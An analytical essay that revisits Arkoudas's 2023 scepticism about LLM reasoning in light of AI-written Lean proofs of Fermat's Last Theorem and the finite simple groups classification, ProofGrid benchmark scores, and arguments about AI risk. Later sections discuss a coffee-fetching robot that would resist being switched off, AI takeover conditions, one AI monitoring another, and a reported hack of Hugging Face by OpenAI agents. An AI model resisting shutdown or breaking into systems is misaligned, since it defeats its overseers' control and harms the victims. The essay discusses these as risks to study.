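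Kautz (2024), in *Tools Are All You Need*, took nearly the opposite view, that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true artificial intelligence. His evidence was a small case study. GPT-4 got a puzzle about three house owners and their pets wrong. Kautz then told it how to call a SAT solver. It translated the clues into a logical formula, and the solver returned an arrangement that satisfied them all. (The puzzle has a second solution, with Bob and Charles swapped, which the solver had no instruction to look for.)

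Other translations went wrong. In a puzzle about four ambassadors, GPT-4 left out the unstated assumption that no two had the same field of expertise or the same number of years of experience. In another problem, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, who is looking at George, who is not married, and the task is to decide whether it follows that a married person is looking at an unmarried one. This has the same structure as Arkoudas's problem about the green blocks, with Anne in place of the middle block. GPT-4 gave the solver the premises and the conclusion, which tests only whether they can all be true at once. It should have given the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion, because the conclusion follows if those cannot all be true. After Kautz explained this, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula and the solver confirmed that the conclusion follows.

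So Kautz did some of the reasoning himself, by recognising each kind of mistake and writing a prompt to prevent it. That supports Arkoudas's claim that translation is far from straightforward, but not his claim of circularity. A planner needs some ability to reason, but it doesn't need to be able to solve every problem, and much of its work can be trial and error if something reliable checks the results. Suppose that a model's attempts at a proof succeed 5% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A proof checker can then pick out a correct proof that would otherwise go unrecognised among about 95 failed ones. The complexity results do not change this, because Arkoudas himself accepts that real reasoning problems are often easier than the worst case, and he gives no reason why planning should be different.

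### Two very long proofs

Anthropic tested this on a large scale in August 2026, when dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The job took 11 days and 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

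The agents did not plan especially well. In early attempts they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which others. Even then their estimates could be far off. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, and another noticed that it depended on a theorem listed in the project as months of work. On the fifth morning their plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a major theorem, and they finished it that evening. Poor planning could not put a false step into the final proof, because Lean would have rejected it.

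This is strong evidence against the circularity argument, though the agents had help with the planning. People designed the platform, and the proof follows a published exposition of Wiles's argument. The division of labour also differs from the one Kautz recommended. He thought it perverse to build a theorem prover into a neural network, and wanted the tool to do the searching. In the Fermat project, the LLMs found the formal proofs, and Lean's essential job was to check them.

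Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he found none. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, so this added little to his confidence in the theorem.

Checking was more valuable for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a proof of 43.1 million lines in Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem,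 a key component. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion that turned out to have counterexamples. The theorem is true, but it needed a new proof.

Humans directed this project more heavily than the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents a blueprint of the argument at the start, which is included on their project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Arkoudas wrote in 2023 that humans guided many computer proofs while automated reasoners filled in tedious details. Three years later, even with this direction, AI agents were writing whole proofs on this scale, including the repairs.

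### Results without formal proof

LLMs can also do serious mathematics in ordinary language. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Only about 45% of them came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. OpenAI has since retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is a low rate, although it counts only the errors found so far.

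A system can therefore reason well without a proof checker. But Arkoudas's argument for checking was about confidence, and it still holds. A reader of an unchecked paper has to trust it or spend a long time checking it, and Buzzard describes checking LLM-generated mathematics as typically an "extremely costly human-led process". Formal proof can also help with discovery. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses while working on new results.

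The Fermat project gives some support to Arkoudas's other proposal, that LLMs could check reasoning in ordinary language. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written. They caught several false statements early, which saved effort. Lean could not have done this, because it can reject a bad proof but does not indicate when a proof is impossible. The guarantee that the finished proofs were correct still came from Lean.

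That guarantee depends on the checker having no serious bugs, and in 2026 AI agents found several in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made a nonsensical proof appear valid, although a standard check of the proof's assumptions exposed it. The best protection is to run the same proof through several independently written kernels. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes four additions to Lean, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a form of set theory is consistent, so some trust is always necessary. But that trust is placed in a few programs that many people can examine, and longer proofs do not require more of it.

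### Proving the right statement

Langley points out that once a statement is correct, in principle only the existence of a proof matters, and nobody needs to read the proof. People still need to read the statement, because a checker confirms only that the proof establishes a particular formal sentence, not that the sentence expresses what the author meant.

This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers and powers, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library. The statement of the classification is harder to read. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote it in Lean without the proof, and still had to define the 26 groups that belong to none of the infinite families. A mistake in one of those definitions could turn the statement into a different theorem.

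The formal statement can also differ from the intended one in a more obvious way. Buzzard writes, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

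Software has the same problem. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Arkoudas's compiler theorem has a gap too, because his definitions do not give a value for division by zero. An engineer relying on the theorem would have to notice this and decide what the machine should do.

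Experts can agree on specifications for sorting and arithmetic once they have found the gaps, but they can't for many safety requirements. There is no agreed formal definition of deceiving a user or giving a patient reasonable advice, and people who tried to write one would disagree about values as well as wording. For this reason, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello left the choice of ethical code to humans when they proposed that robots should take only provably permissible actions. Even with a good code, the proof would start from premises about the situation, and those can be false. A model could prove that a drug is permissible for anyone who does not take blood thinners, and a checker could confirm every step, but a patient who takes them would still be in danger if the medical record omitted them.

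## What follows for claims about rapid AI progress and risk?

GPT-4's failures imply less about rapid AI progress and risk than Arkoudas thought in 2023. They were a good reason not to trust the model with serious software or science, but a poor guide to how its successors would perform. They also have little bearing on misuse, in which people supply the aims and can supply much of the reasoning.

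Arkoudas wrote that using generative AI in software development, science or engineering was "fraught with serious risks" for anything beyond tedious tasks. He accepted it as a kind of powerful autocomplete, but feared that it would spread buggy code on a large scale. He also called scenarios in which a rogue AI subjugates humankind, or people use AI for sinister purposes, "exceedingly far-fetched". He argued that calls for new policies and institutions to guard against the most advanced system or its "descendants" were "at best comically premature" when that system could not tell left from right. At worst, he thought, such measures would take time and money from more pressing problems.

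In the same paper, Arkoudas had "little doubt" that LLMs would keep improving in the near future. So his case against the policies depends on how far and how fast he expected LLMs to improve, and he didn't estimate either.

### What doubts about scaling laws support

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that predicts how well a larger or longer-trained model will predict text. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For each token in a test text, take −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token, and then average the results. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits on it, and one that gives it 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. A typical law has the form

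*L* = *c* + *a*/*C*ᵏ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *a*, *c* and *k* are constants estimated from past models.

Arkoudas called the evidence for these scaling laws flimsy and objected that they keep changing and rest on questionable assumptions. He added that nobody understands how a model's size and training relate to important abilities such as reasoning. This gap is serious because a large improvement in reasoning can barely change a model's average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a deduction with two possible outcomes. A model that goes from guessing these tokens to predicting them all correctly with certainty lowers its average loss by only 1/1000 of a bit. A smoothly falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a model will learn to reason.

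The same calculation also weakens the case for slow progress, because it means that reasoning could improve a great deal with hardly any change in the loss. Doubt about scaling laws makes both fast and slow progress harder to rule out. To conclude that progress will be slow, Arkoudas would have needed another argument, such as a proof that systems built on LLMs cannot reason well. He thought it implausible that such systems could reason well but declined to rule it out.

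Uncertainty about timing is also a weak reason to put off policy. If an institution takes five years to build, and there is a 10% chance that dangerous systems will arrive within that time, it may be worth starting now, depending on what the institution would cost and whether it would work. Arkoudas has a better case against people who treat a scaling curve as a timetable, and he complained that calls for policy often appealed to "the latest 'scaling law'".

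### How GPT-4's descendants did on his own test

In 2023, Arkoudas's rule was to judge each system by testing it, and he later tested some of GPT-4's descendants. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025) introduced ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check and complete formal proofs and a program marks the results. They reported that the best models performed impressively, but they also found systematic failures.

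The longer 2026 version covers 15 tasks and 24 models. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou began the work in late 2024, the leading models made elementary errors throughout, and the two worried that the tasks that are now their easiest might be too hard. Within a year the best models could do those tasks easily. On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%.

Some of the other tasks use equations as rewriting rules. For example, given *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, *x*) and *g*(*a*, *x*) = *h*(*x*), one can rewrite *f*(*a*) as *g*(*a*, *a*) and then as *h*(*a*). In the checking task, a model is given 200 such proofs, about half of which contain one planted error. It has to judge whether each proof is correct, which it could do half the time by guessing. It also has to explain in detail why every step of a correct proof works, or exactly what went wrong in an incorrect one.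 In the gap-filling task, the model has to supply a run of missing steps, typically 11 or 12. The models below are in order of release.

| Model | Checking: right verdict | Checking: right verdict and full explanation | Gap-filling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 4% | 3% |
| o3 | 88% | 58% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 75% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 93% | 82% |

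GPT-4o's scores support one of Arkoudas's complaints from 2023. It could explain its verdict on a proof properly only 4% of the time, so its 62% score for verdicts is weak evidence that it could check proofs. The later models' scores show how quickly that complaint stopped applying to the best systems. Arkoudas, who wrote the paper's conclusions, describes "extraordinary progress at a rapid pace". He also describes GPT-4 a little more mildly than before, as "essentially incapable of sustained reasoning" rather than "utterly incapable of reasoning", the phrase in the 2023 paper.

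Arkoudas credits the progress partly to methods other than next-token prediction. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Many systems search among possible answers, use verifiers to guide the search, and learn from the results. Arkoudas suggests that the gains may come more from these additions than from any fix for the underlying weakness with symbols. If he is right, he may have been justified in doubting that next-token prediction alone would produce a general reasoner. But that doubt was never a good basis for forecasting, because developers could add other methods.

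### What the best models still get wrong

On the gap-filling task, accuracy falls as the gap gets longer and as the number of available equations grows. When both are large, the models almost always fail. ProofGrid also includes harder challenges that no model in the study solved.

Arkoudas is more concerned about what he calls epistemic instability. In the middle of a long proof, a model may write a step that it would recognise as invalid if shown that step alone. He compares this to working in a big, noisy room, because everything else in the model's context can interfere with the step at hand. Even without such interference, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Instability makes errors more likely, because the model is less accurate on steps within a long task than on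 steps tested separately.

This may matter for safety too, because a model could state a safety rule correctly when asked and still break it halfway through a long job. That is an extrapolation, since ProofGrid tests only logic and Arkoudas does not discuss safety rules.

Formal proof is also one of the tidiest kinds of work, because the model has all the information it needs, the rules are exact, and a program can check the answer. In discussing forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually, the podcaster Robert Wiblin treats the gap between tidy and messy work as one of the field's four biggest unresolved questions. Wiblin (2026) describes some odd attempts to measure this gap, including simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with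 staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

People who expect AGI to take a long time can therefore accept every score in the table and still point out that models struggle with complex real-world tasks. They can add that a high score in logic does not show that a model could run a café, let alone take over a country. People who expect AGI soon can reply that sceptics said similar things about reasoning in 2023. ProofGrid's results don't show which side is right, but they do rule out "they cannot reason" as a reason for expecting a long wait.

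### Does weak reasoning make a system safe?

Arkoudas sensibly inferred from GPT-4's weak reasoning that it posed little risk of a takeover. A system that cannot work out a furniture arrangement after repeated corrections is unlikely to plan the overthrow of a government. But the inference gets weaker as reasoning improves, and he now accepts that the best systems can reason. Better reasoning alone doesn't make a takeover likely, because a system would also need access to money or machines and a reason to act against people, and people would have to fail to stop it. Anyone who still considers the danger remote now has to argue that those other conditions are unlikely to be met.

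Poor reasoning is also dangerous, as Arkoudas's warning about software implies. Faulty code or medical advice that results from bad reasoning can do harm, and the harm is greater if people trust it.

Misplaced confidence adds to the problem. In the gap-filling task, models also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou translated into probabilities. Some models' stated confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. They work out what even a smaller error would cost. Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 95% sure. Someone who believed it would think it fair to risk $19 to win $1, and would lose an average of $5 a bet:

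0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $19 = −$5

The best models are better calibrated when their confidence is highest. At near-certain confidence, GPT-5.2's accuracy was within one percentage point of its confidence, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within about five. But GPT-5.2 was off by as much as 50 points at other confidence levels, so its users could not rely on its confidence in general.

The warning against using LLMs for serious software was sound for GPT-4 but has aged less well as general advice, since LLMs now prove properties of real programs and write millions of lines of checked proof. Their work still needs a check that does not depend on the model itself. In 2023 Arkoudas suggested that other LLMs might be trained to check reasoning in ordinary language, but in 2026 he sees "an air of circularity" in using one LLM to judge another, at least when nobody has established that the judging model is reliable.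 A checker for NDL, by contrast, takes only a few pages of code, which people can read or even prove correct. His objection to LLM judges would also apply to a company that relied on one AI system to watch another for dangerous behaviour.

### Can something that wants nothing be dangerous?

In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Arkoudas gives a different argument that does not depend on how well AI reasons. He writes that the rogue-AI scenarios would be absurd even if AI were already superhumanly intelligent, because LLMs have no desires, beliefs or other mental states. To think otherwise, he says, is like expecting a laptop to get wet because it is simulating a hurricane. He also borrows the psychologist Steven Pinker's point that aeroplanes now fly better than birds, but nobody expects them to swoop down on rabbits.

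Arkoudas's reason is that only brains, or systems with the same "causal powers", can produce genuine mental states, and that digital computers running neural networks lack those powers. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, though Arkoudas names no source for it. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to answer Chinese messages. The replies convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding, and that a machine with a mind would need causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. Many philosophers reject the argument. A common reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system might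 understand Chinese even though the person does not.

Even if Searle is right, that does not mean AI is harmless, because harm depends on what a system does, not on whether it feels anything. A heat-seeking missile has no desire to hit an aircraft, but it changes course when the aircraft does. A system has a goal in this sense if it selects actions that tend to produce a certain result and adjusts them when something gets in the way.

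The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death.

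Pinker's comparison is still a fair objection to one version of the worry. Greater intelligence does not by itself give a system any particular goal, and a program that only predicts text may not pursue anything across different situations. But developers now build agents from LLMs and give them goals. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked on it for 11 days and revised their plans. We need experiments to find out whether such agents would resist being switched off, because a lack of feelings would not rule this out.

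The hurricane comparison also has a weakness, because planning is more like calculation than like rain. Simulated rain isn't wet, but a simulated calculation produces a real answer, and a chess program without desires can still win a real game. The commands in a computer's plan can likewise have real effects if the computer is connected to the internet. Arkoudas is willing to compare an LLM with an engineer by their solutions alone, so he could hardly object to judging an LLM's pursuit of goals by the results.

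Wiblin notes that by 2026 OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack was very far from a takeover, and it is not evidence about whether the agents had desires. But the victim of a break-in has much the same problem whether or not the attacker has desires, and preventing such incidents is a reasonable job for the kinds of policies and institutions that Arkoudas dismissed.

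### People who use AI to do harm

Arkoudas limits his footnote about absent desires to rogue AI, and the argument does not apply to misuse, because a person who uses an LLM to commit fraud supplies the desire. His only remaining ground for calling misuse far-fetched is that LLMs reason poorly. But a swindler mainly needs plausible messages, and writing them takes little of the deductive skill that GPT-4 lacked. Arkoudas was writing about "dystopian scenarios", so he may have meant only catastrophic misuse, not everyday crime.

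A model whose reasoning is too unreliable for engineering could still be useful to criminals, even for more technical attacks. Unlike an engineer, who needs methods that work every time, an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt to break into a computer has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The attacker doesn't need a proof checker to find the attempt that worked, because they can see when they have gained access.

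Arkoudas does not return to AI takeover, misuse or policy in his 2026 conclusions, and he appears to have made no public statement about them since 2023, so his current view of them is unknown. He could consistently accept that the best models reason and still hold that they have no desires, but he would then have no argument for dismissing the danger of misuse.
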